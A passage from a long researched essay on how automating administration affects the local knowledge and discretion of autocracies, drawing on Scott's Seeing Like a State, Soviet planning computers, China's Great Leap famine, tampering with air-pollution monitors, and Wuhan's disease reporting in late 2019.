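# What autocracies lose in local knowledge and discretion when they automate administration

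## Did central planners fail for want of local knowledge or of computing power?

Several twentieth-century governments tried to run farming or industry by plan from the capital, and some of the most ambitious attempts ended in disaster. Two competing explanations lead to opposite forecasts for automated administration. One is that planners lacked knowledge that only people on the spot had, in which case a faster machine in the capital would have changed little. The other is that planners had the facts but could not process them in time, in which case computers should have made planning work, and today's far cheaper computers should do so more easily.

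In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book on failed state schemes, the political scientist James C. Scott made the best-known case that planners failed because they lacked local knowledge. His argument resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning, but Scott rejects Hayek's free-market conclusion and thinks large corporations simplify the world about as crudely as states do.

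Scott holds that four things must come together before a state does harm on the largest scale. The state must have made society legible, which means simplifying it into forms that officials can count and administer, such as fixed surnames, land registers and standard measures. Its rulers must be strongly confident that they can redesign society from above on scientific lines, a belief Scott calls high modernism. They must command an authoritarian state that is willing to use force. And civil society must be too weak to resist, as it often is after war, revolution or economic collapse. Legibility alone does not cause such harm, and Scott points out that welfare and public health depend on it. He adds that high-modernist planners who had to bargain with organised citizens sometimes produced useful reforms.

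These conditions explain why a state attempts a disastrous scheme. Scott explains why the scheme then fails by comparing it to a work-to-rule strike. Workers can nearly halt a factory by following every written instruction to the letter, because production depends on habits and improvisations that no rulebook contains. A collective farm likewise depends on informal practices that its planners did not write down and often did not know about, and it runs badly when they suppress those practices. The planners' rules leave out what Scott calls mētis, practical knowledge that comes only from experience.

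### Soviet collective farms

Between early 1930 and 1934 the Soviet state forced its peasants into collective farms. The Bolsheviks knew little about the countryside, and at the time of the revolution the party had only 494 peasant members in all of Russia. Land had since changed hands in many villages, and the old registers no longer matched the fields. The peasants were partly responsible for Moscow's ignorance, because village communes had long hidden land from officials, who could tax a field or take its grain if they knew its size. The 1917 census had missed about 15 per cent of the land the communes ploughed.

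Planners replaced this tangle with large farms that specialised in a few products and took their sowing plans and delivery quotas from above. The planners seldom checked local conditions. In March 1930 an official visiting the Urals complained that twelve agronomists had spent twenty days writing a production plan for a commune that did not exist, without leaving their offices. Near Velikie Luki, planners divided a scheme of 80,000 hectares into thirty-two equal squares on a map, ignoring villages, rivers, hills and swamps. One farm received orders to plough up the meadows that fed its livestock. Another had to double its hayfields, and the new total included private plots and quicksand.

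The campaign and the famine that followed killed at least 3 or 4 million people, and some estimates exceed 20 million. More than half of the country's livestock went to slaughter. For the next fifty years the yields of many crops stayed flat or fell below those of the 1920s.

Scott nevertheless calls collectivisation a qualified success for a ruler who mainly wanted grain and obedience. The state took roughly 63 per cent of the 1931 harvest, decided what farmers grew and what they earned, and destroyed the village institutions through which peasants had organised against it. This complicates any claim about what autocracies lose when they discard local knowledge, because the rulers who decide to discard it may not bear the loss. The farms survived for sixty years partly because their members broke the rules, using barter, grey markets and private plots to make up for some of the waste.

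### Planned villages in Tanzania

Tanzania's government had gentler aims. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farming families to live in villages so that the state could bring them schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. At first he insisted that they move by choice. Few did, and in December 1973 he made village living compulsory. By 1976 officials had resettled at least 5 million people.

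The planners worked fast and from general ideas of a modern village, with houses close together in straight lines along a road and fields in single-crop blocks outside. In a 1970 rehearsal in the Dodoma region, planning teams had one day for each village, and the national campaign stretched them further. Officials liked roadside sites because they could reach and inspect them easily. Many sites were far from firewood and water, or held more people and animals than the land could feed. Until then, farmers had moved their plots from time to time, mixed several crops in one field and spread out their homesteads, which suited a dry and uncertain environment that they knew well.

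Farmers in neighbouring Malawi knew things about their soil that officials did not. In the lower Shire Valley, colonial agricultural officers told farmers to plant on ridges to stop soil erosion, and the farmers resisted. Later research showed that the farmers were right. On that sandy soil, ridges caused deeper gullies in the rainy season and dried the ground out in the dry season, which encouraged white ants to attack the roots.

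Tanzania's food production fell badly, and the country had to import large amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Scott also describes the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of fifteen communal villages that young party members had founded on their own from 1960. Nyerere held up one of the villages as a model of rural socialism. When officials ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, which the villagers thought laborious and unprofitable, the association protested, and in 1968 the government banned it and seized its assets. The villagers shared the government's declared goals and knew how to pursue them locally, but the government gave up their knowledge because it would not accept their independence.

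### What the cases can bear

Scott chose schemes that failed, so a sceptic can fairly ask about those that worked. To save space, he cut a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American programme of dams and regional development that planners elsewhere admired. That chapter might have shown how a grand regional plan fares in a rich democracy. Scott narrows his claim by expecting catastrophe only where all four of his conditions are present. But he does not look for schemes that succeeded under all four, and without that search nobody can tell how often the combination leads to catastrophe.

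Terror and bad incentives are a more serious rival explanation. A farmer who knows how to grow rye will grow little of it for a state that pays a fifth of the market price, as the Soviet state did for grain from 1928. Scott concedes that the poor record of Soviet farming was "overdetermined", and names Trofim Lysenko's false biology, Stalin's obsessions, wartime conscription and the weather among its causes. He also counts the foot-dragging of unfree workers as a separate cause, alongside a planning apparatus that could not respond to local conditions.

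Tanzania partly supports his argument, since a much milder government also failed there. But police and militia burned and demolished houses, officials threatened to withhold famine relief, and moving 5 million people would have disrupted harvests however well informed the plan was. The timing also weakens the case, because the heavy food imports began in 1973 and Nyerere gave his general order only in December of that year.

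The groundnut scheme in colonial Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) shows the effect of ignorance more clearly. After the Second World War, a Unilever subsidiary and the colonial government set out to clear 3 million acres of bush and grow peanuts with machines and European managers. They deliberately bypassed African smallholders, so neither terror nor confiscated harvests can explain the scheme's failure. By 1950 the managers had cleared less than a tenth of the land and grown fewer nuts than they had sown, and they gave up. The planners had set aside nine weeks to inspect the ground, much of it from the air, and had not accounted for clay that packed hard in the dry season, irregular rain, or crop diseases that no available variety could resist.

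This is strong evidence that ignorance of local conditions can ruin a plan even without terror, but weaker evidence that the plan needed people with mētis. Soil maps, rain gauges and a few seasons of trial plots would have revealed most of what went wrong. Surveyors can codify that kind of local knowledge by putting it into a form that others can store and use, and a modern state with satellites and sensors would have much less excuse for lacking it.

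Scott's most useful reply to his critics compares crops within the Soviet system. Collective farms did well enough with wheat, rye and other grains but badly with fruit, vegetables, eggs and dairy products, most of which came from their members' tiny private plots. Wheat needs little care between sowing and harvest, tolerates rough handling and keeps for months. Raspberries need particular soil, yearly pruning and several pickings by hand, and they spoil within hours if packed too tightly. The same regime governed both crops, so its brutality alone cannot explain the difference. But incentives might, because families had far more reason to work hard on their own plots. Scott mentions interest and skill together and does not try to separate them.

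The comparison also accounts for the state schemes that succeeded. Scott grants that a few experts at the centre are the best people to run space programmes, transport networks, flood control and the fight against epidemics. He claims that central direction suits tasks that are alike from place to place and in which small errors do little harm. A standard pension payment is much like wheat in this respect.

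Henry Farrell observes in *High Modernism made our world* that Scott, an anarchist, greatly preferred the knowledge people build up about their land and neighbours to the kind modern states use. Scott denies romanticising this practical knowledge. He writes that it often goes together with domination and exclusion, and argues only that formal schemes cannot do without some of it.

### The plan for a national computer network

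Soviet planners had good reason to suspect that they lacked computing power. In a large enterprise, the planning department could take six months to prepare the yearly plan, which at one Moscow electrical factory ran to more than 8,000 documents and about 4 million figures. Whenever the ministry changed its targets, a full recalculation by hand would have taken another three or four months. These figures come from the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor who drew on hundreds of Soviet publications and on Western specialists such as Martin Cave and William Conyngham.

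The remedy came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch 2015) describes how Soviet journalists and philosophers denounced the subject in the early 1950s and how the party later embraced it, calling it crucial to building communism in its 1961 programme. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries by 1970.

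Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, made the first proposal for a national system in 1959. He wanted civilian planners to share the army's computers, but the army refused, according to the P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician and computer scientist, later designed a much larger system, the All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials OGAS. It was to link the country's enterprises, ministries and planning bodies in one network. State plans would still decide what factories made, but computer models would help planners foresee and correct imbalances. According to one analysis, the system would need 200 regional computer centres, 2,500 centres for branches of industry and 22,000 others.

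Glushkov presented his idea for OGAS, a national computer network, to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. The media historian Benjamin Peters describes the meeting in *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay on the website of the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development. Glushkov did not get the funding. Sources differ on what the party congress of 1971 decided. According to the P2P Foundation, it endorsed only more local information systems, while the CIA contractor wrote that it approved the OGAS concept. Both can be right if the delegates approved the idea but left the network without funds. That would fit the outcome, since the country got thousands of separate systems and no national network.

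Rivalry inside the government did much to defeat OGAS, the proposed Soviet computer network for managing the economy. In the 1960s, the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan, the state planning committee, fought over who would run an earlier version. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, saw OGAS as a threat to his ministry. In a piece for CaMP Anthropology, Benjamin Peters argues that ministries could resist because planning never worked as it did on paper, which left them free to pursue their own interests. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he adds that reformers who thought in terms of systems struggled to account for informal factors.

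A reviewer at the arts organisation Furtherfield disputes this reading, accusing Peters of using the network's failure to portray the Soviet Union as too corrupt and bureaucratic for progress, and of undervaluing what its cyberneticists achieved. Olga Kitova and Vladimir Kitov make a similar complaint in an abstract that appears in the P2P Foundation's *History of the Automated Systems for Managing the National Economy*. They say recent English-language histories could lead scholars to think Soviet computer research was worth little. These objections concern the quality of the science and do little to challenge the account of the ministries.

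The Soviet Union never built OGAS, so nobody knows how a working national network would have affected the plan. The fair test of Soviet computing is how it performed in the factories.

### What the factory computers did

From 1966 the Soviet government paid for automated management systems (ASU) at every level of the economy. Spending rose from 1 billion roubles in 1966–70 to a projected 11 billion in 1981–85. By the end of 1985 enterprises had 3,672 management systems, enough for 8.4 per cent of the country's industrial enterprises and about a third of those with more than 500 employees.

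In practice the computers did bookkeeping, although enthusiasts had expected them to suggest the best decisions or even make them. They handled wages, stocks, production schedules, the arithmetic of the yearly plan, and reports to the ministry. Accounting made up 40 to 50 per cent of their calculations in the 1970s. Linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, had some local successes, and one radio factory in Barnaul raised output by 7 per cent with optimal planning. But of twenty-two mathematical models that specialists designed for the construction industry, only two were in practical use ten years later.

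The CIA contractor judged that the economic and social setting mattered more than poor hardware, the simplest explanation for the failure. The most common mainframes broke down about once a week, terminals and large disk drives were scarce, and data often travelled over the ordinary telephone network, but the contractor noted that by the mid-1980s users no longer named hardware and software as their main complaint. An abstract in the *Communications of the ACM* for *MIS in Soviet industrial enterprise*, an assessment from the same period, likewise presents the programme as an example of how much information systems depend on the society around them.

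Gerovitch describes the ministries as behaving like separate fiefdoms. Each built an information system that could not exchange data with the others, and used it to protect its own position. He reports that the number of documents circulating in the economry rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. Computers can hardly have caused all of this increase, since more than nine in ten industrial enterprises had no management system of their own, but the figure suggests that computers did nothing to slow the growth in paperwork.

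False figures did more harm than missing ones. Factory managers padded their requests for metal because deliveries were unreliable, and they had reason to understate their capacity because the ministry based each year's target on what the factory had last achieved. Collective farmers had learned the same lesson about grain quotas in the 1930s. Officials at each level made the numbers look better before passing them upward, and according to Gerovitch, accurate information circulated only locally, like banned books. Even honest data took a lot of work to prepare. The essay *Optimizing things in the USSR* cites a Soviet researcher who spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent on modelling.

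Managers also needed to make deals that official plans did not allow. They hoarded stocks, employed fixers to find scarce parts, paid idle workers while supplies were late, and borrowed next month's output to meet this month's target. An integrated computer system would have left evidence of all this. With sensors on the shop floor and software to analyse the readings, the CIA contractor wrote, a director would stand "naked before his critics". Handwritten accounts were safer because inspectors found discrepancies late or never, and a manager could blame a clerk's mistake. Superiors had reason not to interfere, since they too had to show that their factories had met the plan.

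A group of Soviet specialists wrote that planning in practice differed so sharply from the official instructions that one could speak of two planning mechanisms, "the real and the normative". Programmers had automated the normative one. At a television factory in Lviv, a computer tracked production to within minutes, but supplies arrived on schedules of three to four months, and lost working time barely changed. In the oil industry, computers produced optimal plans unrelated to the official targets, and workers followed the targets because their bonuses depended on them.

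The fishing ministry did better by settling for less than the computed optimum. Its officials let trawler captains choose plans that were 3 to 4 per cent better than the traditional ones, though still 7 to 8 per cent worse than the optimum. The captains kept some discretion over how to apply the plan, and the ministry got a modest gain that was achievable in practice.

This supports Scott's argument in part. Soviet computer systems ran into informal practices that their designers had left out, as he would predict. But his argument needs amending, because much of the missing knowledge was not tacit, and people could have put it into words. A factory director knew how much the plant could produce and how much steel was in the yard, and could have entered both numbers into the computer, but had strong reasons not to. The centre depended on people who knew more than it did and had different goals,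 which economists call a principal-agent problem.

### How much of the problem was calculation?

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), works through a thought experiment in which a Soviet planner has a modern computer. It separates the computation a plan requires from the other things a planner needs.

Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who pioneered linear programming, set the problem up as follows. The planner chooses the quantity of every good. Each good carries a weight that expresses how much the planner values it, and the aim is to make the weighted total as large as possible. The plan must also respect constraints: so much cotton, so many hours on each machine, so much labour. If there are n quantities to choose and m constraints, and the planner will accept an error of ε, the best guarantee Shalizi could cite put the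 number of arithmetic steps in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of goods, computing time grows roughly as the number of goods to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a less accurate answer saves very little time, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error.

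In 1983 the Soviet economy made about 12 million distinct products. A good desktop program of 2012 could solve a linear problem of that size in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a plan that takes account of transport has to treat the same winter coat in Smolensk and in Moscow as two goods, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only a thousand locations, the 12 million quantities become 12 billion, and the one-second calculation takes about a thousand years. Calculating only the right prices and letting enterprises trade at them would not have helped, since nobody has found a way to compute the prices that is easier than computing the plan.

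Part of this obstacle has since shrunk. Shalizi expected that after about a decade of progress, a desktop machine could realistically achieve the one second he had generously assumed, and a government today would use data centres with many thousands of processors. Mathematicians have also found faster algorithms than the one behind his formula. A rich state may now be able to compute a rough national plan with a thousand locations. A plan with a million locations, or one that also tracks goods by date, would be much harder, because each further thousandfold increase in the size of the problem multiplies the work enormously.

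Fixed costs make the planner's problem harder still. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel whether it carries one passenger or a hundred, so a planner cannot order half a flight for half the cost. Most large industries have such costs. They violate the assumption behind linear programming and its close relatives, and no general method solves the resulting problems efficiently at scale. A planner can get around this by dividing the economy into many small problems and ignoring most of the links between them. Shalizi remarks that each piece then looks very much like a firm, and that the mismatches between pieces look very much like the market disorder that planning was meant to cure.

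Apart from computing speed, the planner needs true data about resources and capacities, and weights for comparing goods. Statistical methods can cope with errors that fall evenly on both sides, but people who lie to planners push the figures in the direction that suits them, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical way of dealing with that. To set the weights, somebody has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and do the same for millions of other goods in thousands of places. Kantorovich assumed that planners already knew the proportions in which they wanted everything, but somebody still has to choose those proportions.

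Shalizi argues that planners could not simply follow a dictator's preferences, because a dictator has no more real preferences about 12 million products than anyone else. He has to delegate the details, and his subordinates fill them in by bargaining, guesswork and favouritism. Even a plan that everyone had agreed on would disappoint, because people guess wrongly about what they want, so planners would need some way to learn of the disappointment and adjust. Markets provide such feedback through what sells, though it gives more weight to people with more money, and Shalizi knew of no substitute that was as informative.

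Cheap computing has removed the breakdowns, the scarce terminals and the months of clerical arithmetic, and it has loosened the limit on calculation. It has also partly dealt with false data, since meters, scanners and satellites now record many things that a Soviet ministry had to take on a manager's word. But they record what a factory made, and the ministry most wanted to know what it could have made. Only the people who ran the factory could judge that, and more sensors would have given them new reasons to work slowly while being measured. Rivalry between ministries and the choice of what to maximise are political matters that computing cannot settle. Cheaper monitoring could even make things worse if it stops managers from trading favours informally before the official system can deliver supplies.

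### From fixed categories to learned ones

Conclusions about five-year plans do not carry over directly to modern machine learning, which works differently. Bolshevik planners began with a category, such as the grain farm of 2,500 hectares, and forced the countryside to fit it. A learning algorithm draws its groupings from patterns in large numbers of records and can revise them as new records arrive. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) call the use of such algorithms to organise social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism". They see the algorithms as sorting people and things into classes as a bureaucracy does, though by very different means, and as allocating things and adjusting to the response as a market does, though with feedback that works differently from prices.

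This appears to answer part of Scott's complaint. A system that corrects itself from millions of observations may detect that ridges fail on sandy soil without anyone in the capital asking a farmer. But Farrell and Fourcade identify a loss of visibility. A peasant could see the quota and knew which official to appeal to, whereas people mostly can't see the feedback that shapes an algorithm's decisions about them. The results can also pass for their own true wishes, even though the system has done much to shape them.

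In a reply in *High-Tech Modernism*, the economist William Janeway (2023) says that the idea seems designed for advanced and more or less liberal economies, and calls for more attention to the limits of machine learning in analysing data. Both points matter for autocracies. An online shop collects data from customers who have little reason to disguise what they want to buy. But a state that uses its records to punish people gives them a reason to hide information, as Russian communes did when they hid their fields from the census, and an algorithm trained on those records will reproduce the distortions.

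## Did human officials ever deliver local knowledge to autocratic rulers?

Automation can deprive an autocracy of local knowledge only if its officials were already supplying that knowledge. That needs checking, because Soviet factory directors knew what their plants could make and did not tell Moscow.

Officials can have local knowledge and act on it without passing it on to the ruler. An official may know that a village is short of grain, quietly let its families keep part of the harvest, and still report to the capital that all is well. If software replaces this official, the families lose their protection, but the ruler loses no information, because the official never reported the shortage.

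### The Great Leap famine

Between 1959 and 1961 a famine killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people in China, most of them in the countryside. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to industrialise quickly and collectivise farming. The government blamed local leaders, saying they had exaggerated their harvests and so misled the centre into taking too much grain.

Provincial leaders were partly to blame for China's Great Famine. Kung and Chen (2011) found that politically radical provinces handed over more grain, which explains about 16 per cent of the deaths, and that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion behaved worse. But Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the way the centre set its grain quotas was a larger cause.

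They calculated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day. That is nearly three times the 804 calories they estimate people needed to stay alive, so mass starvation required a very unequal distribution of food. Across 19 provinces, they found that death rates during the famine were higher where the land produced more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect. Because the official harvest figures from those years were unreliable, they estimated harvests from weather, land and population. They also checked the pattern at county level by counting the people in the 1990 census who were born around the famine years.

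The paper's explanation is that the centre fixed each region's quota in advance. It estimated the coming harvest from past ones, left roughly what people needed to live and work, and claimed the rest. Officials often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so in practice the quotas relied on figures at least two years old.

A made-up example shows why fertile regions suffered most. Suppose two districts each need 100 tonnes of grain to feed themselves. Planners expect the fertile district to grow 200 tonnes and the poor one 120, so they set quotas of 100 and 20. If both harvests fall 15 per cent short, the fertile district grows 170 tonnes and keeps 70, while the poor district grows 102 and keeps 82. Meng and colleagues estimate that rigid quotas like these explain 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths.

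Local leaders knew far more about the harvest than the centre did, and they lied about it in both directions. They often reported too little, which pleased the villagers, left grain for private profit and lowered the centre's expectations for the next year. In the late 1950s newspapers listed under-reporting among the "ten evils" of local officials. Leaders reported too much when they were under pressure to meet a quota or wanted promotion. Meng and colleagues suggest that a fixed quota appealed to the centre partly because it did not depend on anyone's honesty, though their statistics do not test this. If this is right, the centre had replaced officials' reports with a rigid and deadly rule long before computers could take over the officials' role.

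Slow communications also played a part. Few rural areas had telephones, it could take weeks to reach a remote collective, and a political purge in 1957 had removed many of the state's statisticians. Modern technology would fix much of that, but it would not have helped Peng Dehuai, the defence minister. He is the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine at the time, which he did at a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959. Many of his colleagues did not believe him, or blamed any shortfall on running the collectives too loosely. That autumn the state took a larger share of the harvest than the year before.

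### What officials leave out of their reports

Researchers can rarely compare what a local government knew with what it told its superiors. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) makes this comparison using leaked emails from a prefecture's propaganda department in south central China. A prefecture is the level of government between a county and a province. The department's staff summarised citizens' online complaints in regular reports, some of which they sent to provincial leaders and others they kept inside the prefecture. The reports from January to November 2014 contained 1,412 entries.

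| Subject of the complaint | Recorded by the prefecture | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

A county counted as having ties if at least two members of the prefecture's top party body had come from there or worked there. Even after Pan and Chen controlled for other reasons to hold a complaint back, such as its importance, its reliability and whether it was the province's business, complaints against the prefecture itself were about 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up. The evidence that counties with ties were protected is weaker, since in the full analysis the effect is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

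The department concealed wrongdoing mainly by leaving it out of its reports. Omission is safer than inventing figures, because a department that files its reports on time has formally done its duty. The province could in principle have found most of the complaints itself, since they stayed on national websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. But provincial governments had limited means of searching social media and still relied mainly on reports from lower levels of government.

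The evidence comes from one prefecture and one email account, and provincial leaders may have learned more by telephone. Pan and Chen argue that hiding things by email would have been riskier if the province had full information from other sources. In a random sample of 54 prefectures, they also found that the leaders of 45 had similar career incentives, which makes the same behaviour plausible elsewhere but doesn't show that it happened.

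At the national level, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly economic growth by about 35 per cent, reporting 2.7 per cent when true growth is 2 per cent. Martinez compared the growth that 184 countries reported between 1992 and 2013 with the increase in their night-time light recorded by satellites. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after he allowed for differences in wealth and economic structure. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he adds that the exaggeration is mostly in public investment and government spending. Autocracies report trade more honestly because outsiders can check it.

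This is good evidence that autocracies publish false numbers, but it does not show who was deceived, because a ruler may know the true figure and publish another. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of the study, China's premier Li Keqiang allegedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable. If so, at least one leader knew not to trust them. According to the same summary, the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the government disliked their findings. Those officials did report what they knew, and their execution gave their successors a strong reason to withhold unwelcome findings.

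### Air monitors

The Chinese state has tried to bypass its own officials by collecting information directly. Its air-pollution monitors and its disease-reporting network had similar aims but very different results.

China's central government judges city leaders partly on the environment, and cities used to report their own air quality. From 2013 the state built a national network of about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the pollution that each city reported just before and just after its monitoring became automatic. The switch would not change the air itself, so a sudden jump would mean that the city had been under-reporting pollution. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher.

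The under-reporting was widespread. A chart published by the American Economic Association shows an estimated increase in more than 70 per cent of the cities, though it is statistically clear in only 33. Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer cities and those with dirtier air had hidden more. Residents had lacked the information too, and after the change they searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

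Local governments soon found ways to interfere with the machines. City environmental bureaus still ran the stations, and some sprayed water near the sensors or, in Xi'an, stuffed cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms of its own choosing. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then began giving other contracts to whichever firm ran their monitors. The chance that a city had given its firm such a contract was 12.5 per cent before the reform and rose by 16.6 percentage points after it. Only leaders young enough for another promotion did this. After a contract, the city's stations recorded less pollution, but satellites did not. The paper estimates that, in cities that signed such contracts, this collusion cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the benefit of bringing in private firms, which is separate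 from the earlier gain from automation.

The economist Lin Yang (2026), in a discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, doubts that the evidence proves tampering. The satellite data cover squares about 10 kilometres wide, so a city that moved its polluters a few kilometres away from a station would produce the same pattern. A city might also hire the firm that runs its monitors because the firm is already there. Still, collusion certainly happened in at least one city, Linfen, where in 2018 the authorities detained 16 people, including staff of one of the six firms, for blocking air inlets, spraying sensors and restarting equipment at night. This had lowered the readings by 30 to 50 per cent. Lin Yang adds that even if Fisman and colleagues are right, the reform made cheating more expensive, because a city now has to pay for it with a real contract.

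A sensor also records only what reaches it. China's river monitors detect pollution only from upstream, and He, Wang and Zhang found that officials were strict with factories just upstream of a monitor and neglected those downstream. Democracies have related problems. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 US air monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where officials seemed to switch some off when they expected high pollution.

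### The disease-reporting network

After officials delayed reporting cases during the 2003 SARS epidemic, China spent 730 million yuan on a network for reporting infectious diseases. Hospitals would enter cases into a computer, and the China CDC, the national disease-control agency, would receive them within hours. A team at the agency watched the incoming data day and night, according to Good Authority. In 2013 the country's top health official reported that the average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020). Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of the China CDC, told the South China Morning Post that the network had worked well for avian flu and plague.

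In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia, the first known cases of COVID-19. Yang Gonghuan said she had learned that the network went unused all month. The New York Times reported, in an article reposted by Energy Bulletin, that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who withheld information to avoid sharing bad news. Local authorities dispute this and say the city and provincial disease-control centres forwarded what they knew. But George Gao, the head of the China CDC, first heard of the outbreak from social media on 30 December, according to the political scientist Dali Yang in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026). In spring 2019 Gao had said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

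By New Year's Eve, Wuhan's officials had the results of clinical and epidemiological investigations, and several laboratories had sequenced the virus. They acted on this by closing the seafood market linked to many of the early cases and starting an emergency programme. But they tried to manage the outbreak within the city and province, and the authorities investigated or punished doctors who passed on warnings. Dali Yang blames the priority given to stability maintenance, the Chinese state's term for preventing and containing protest and unrest. He also finds that officials and experts made honest mistakes, paying too much attention to the market and too little to signs that people were infecting one another. China Leadership Monitor notes that the first expert teams from the central government also failed to see how serious the outbreak was.

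### Why the monitors worked better

An air monitor measures a quantity that its designers defined in advance. It produces a reading whether or not anyone in the city wants one, and officials who dislike the result have to interfere with the equipment. The disease network automated only the delivery of a report. A doctor still had to notice that a case of pneumonia was unusual and connect it with others, and the hospital had to be willing to send the report, so officials could withhold the news just by discouraging people from entering it. The law also required reports mainly on a list of named diseases, and the government added COVID-19 to that list only on 20 January 2020.

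Another possible explanation is that the centre took control of the monitors but left hospitals under local authority. This fits the second stage of the monitoring reforms but not the first. City bureaus ran the stations until 2016, but reported pollution had already jumped when the readings became automatic. Automation therefore made a difference even while local officials still had access to the machines.

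The comparison is limited because it sets hundreds of cities against a single outbreak. The network's success with avian flu and plague also suggests that people report through such a system when they recognise the disease and have a category for it. When the trouble is new and someone would be blamed for it, automated reporting is least able to warn the centre in time to act.

China has since tried to make disease reporting work more like air monitoring. Under rules from December 2025, hospitals are to track visits to fever clinics, and authorities are to watch sources such as online sales of medicine. These numbers rise without anyone having to declare an outbreak, but someone still has to decide whether a rise in cough medicine sales means a new virus or an ordinary winter. Laws passed in 2025 protect people who report in good faith and allow the strictest controls before scientists have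 identified a disease. In February 2026 the government added rewards for the first to report a major outbreak. Dali Yang expects China to do better next time, but he thinks that honesty in the first uncertain days could still damage a local official's career.

### The case for officials

Biased officials can still give their superiors a lot of information, especially about people they have no reason to protect. In eleven months, the prefecture that Pan and Chen studied told its superiors about 139 accusations against its own counties and 17 against itself. It forwarded half of the accusations against counties without ties to its leaders, compared with 42 per cent overall.

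A ruler can have several departments watch the same place, so that each may expose what another hides. This helps only if the departments answer to different superiors. China uses this method to some extent, with police, petition offices and party disciplinary bodies all collecting information. But within a prefecture most of them answer to the same party leaders, who control their promotions. Only a few agencies, such as customs, taxation and statistics, answer mainly to superiors in their own field. Pan and Chen found no clear sign that the prefecture they studied was more open about protests and petitions, which the province might have heard about from other departments.

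Inspection tours have a mixed record. In 2018 the standing committee of China's legislature sent inspectors to eight provinces to check how well officials were applying the infectious disease law. Their report warned of weak local disease-control centres, unstable funding and poor coordination between departments, more than a year before those weaknesses mattered in Wuhan. The inspectors delivered accurate local knowledge, but the central government did not fix the problems in time. The expert teams that went to Wuhan during the outbreak had a harder job, because they had to judge a developing situation from what their hosts showed them. Outside help came from people who did not owe their careers to anyone in Wuhan. According to Dali Yang, visiting specialists from Hong Kong and Taiwan helped in mid-January by asking pointed questions about particular cases, and so did the discovery of infected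 travellers in Thailand and Japan.

Officials may also do their most useful work without reporting it. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third responded. Counties were more likely to respond when the writer threatened to organise a protest or to complain to higher officials. The threat to complain would have no force if superiors already knew about every such problem. It gives a county a reason to resolve the problem before they hear of it. The centre then benefits from having fewer angry citizens, but never learns what the problem was.

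### What is left of the premise

There is strong evidence that officials have local knowledge. Village leaders knew the size of the harvest, and the prefecture kept a careful list of its own alleged misdeeds. But having the facts does not guarantee understanding them. Wuhan's experts misjudged the virus even though they had its genetic sequence.

Officials also act on their knowledge locally, though often to protect themselves. This can suit the central government well when the problem is a neglected road or an unpaid benefit, because a local fix resolves it. It works badly when the problem can spread beyond the district, since an official who tries to contain an epidemic in secret leaves others less time to prepare.

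Officials pass their knowledge upward fairly well when the news reflects badly on somebody else, but poorly when it reflects badly on them or their friends. The centre must also be willing to believe them, and it was not when Peng Dehuai spoke. An autocracy that automates its reporting therefore loses less early warning than it would if officials reliably reported what they knew. For things that a machine can measure, such as air pollution, it will probably learn more than its officials ever told it. The more serious loss may be the discretion that officials exercise without telling anyone.

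## How do Chinese local officials bend rules to keep the peace?

Chinese local officials often end a protest by paying the protesters. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee and her co-author Yonghong Zhang studied this practice between 2008 and 2012 through fieldwork with the lowest levels of government in Shenzhen and Beijing. Their article *The Power of Instability* (2013) calls the system "bargained authoritarianism". Citizens cannot vote their officials out or organise against the party, but they can negotiate over what they will get in return for staying quiet.

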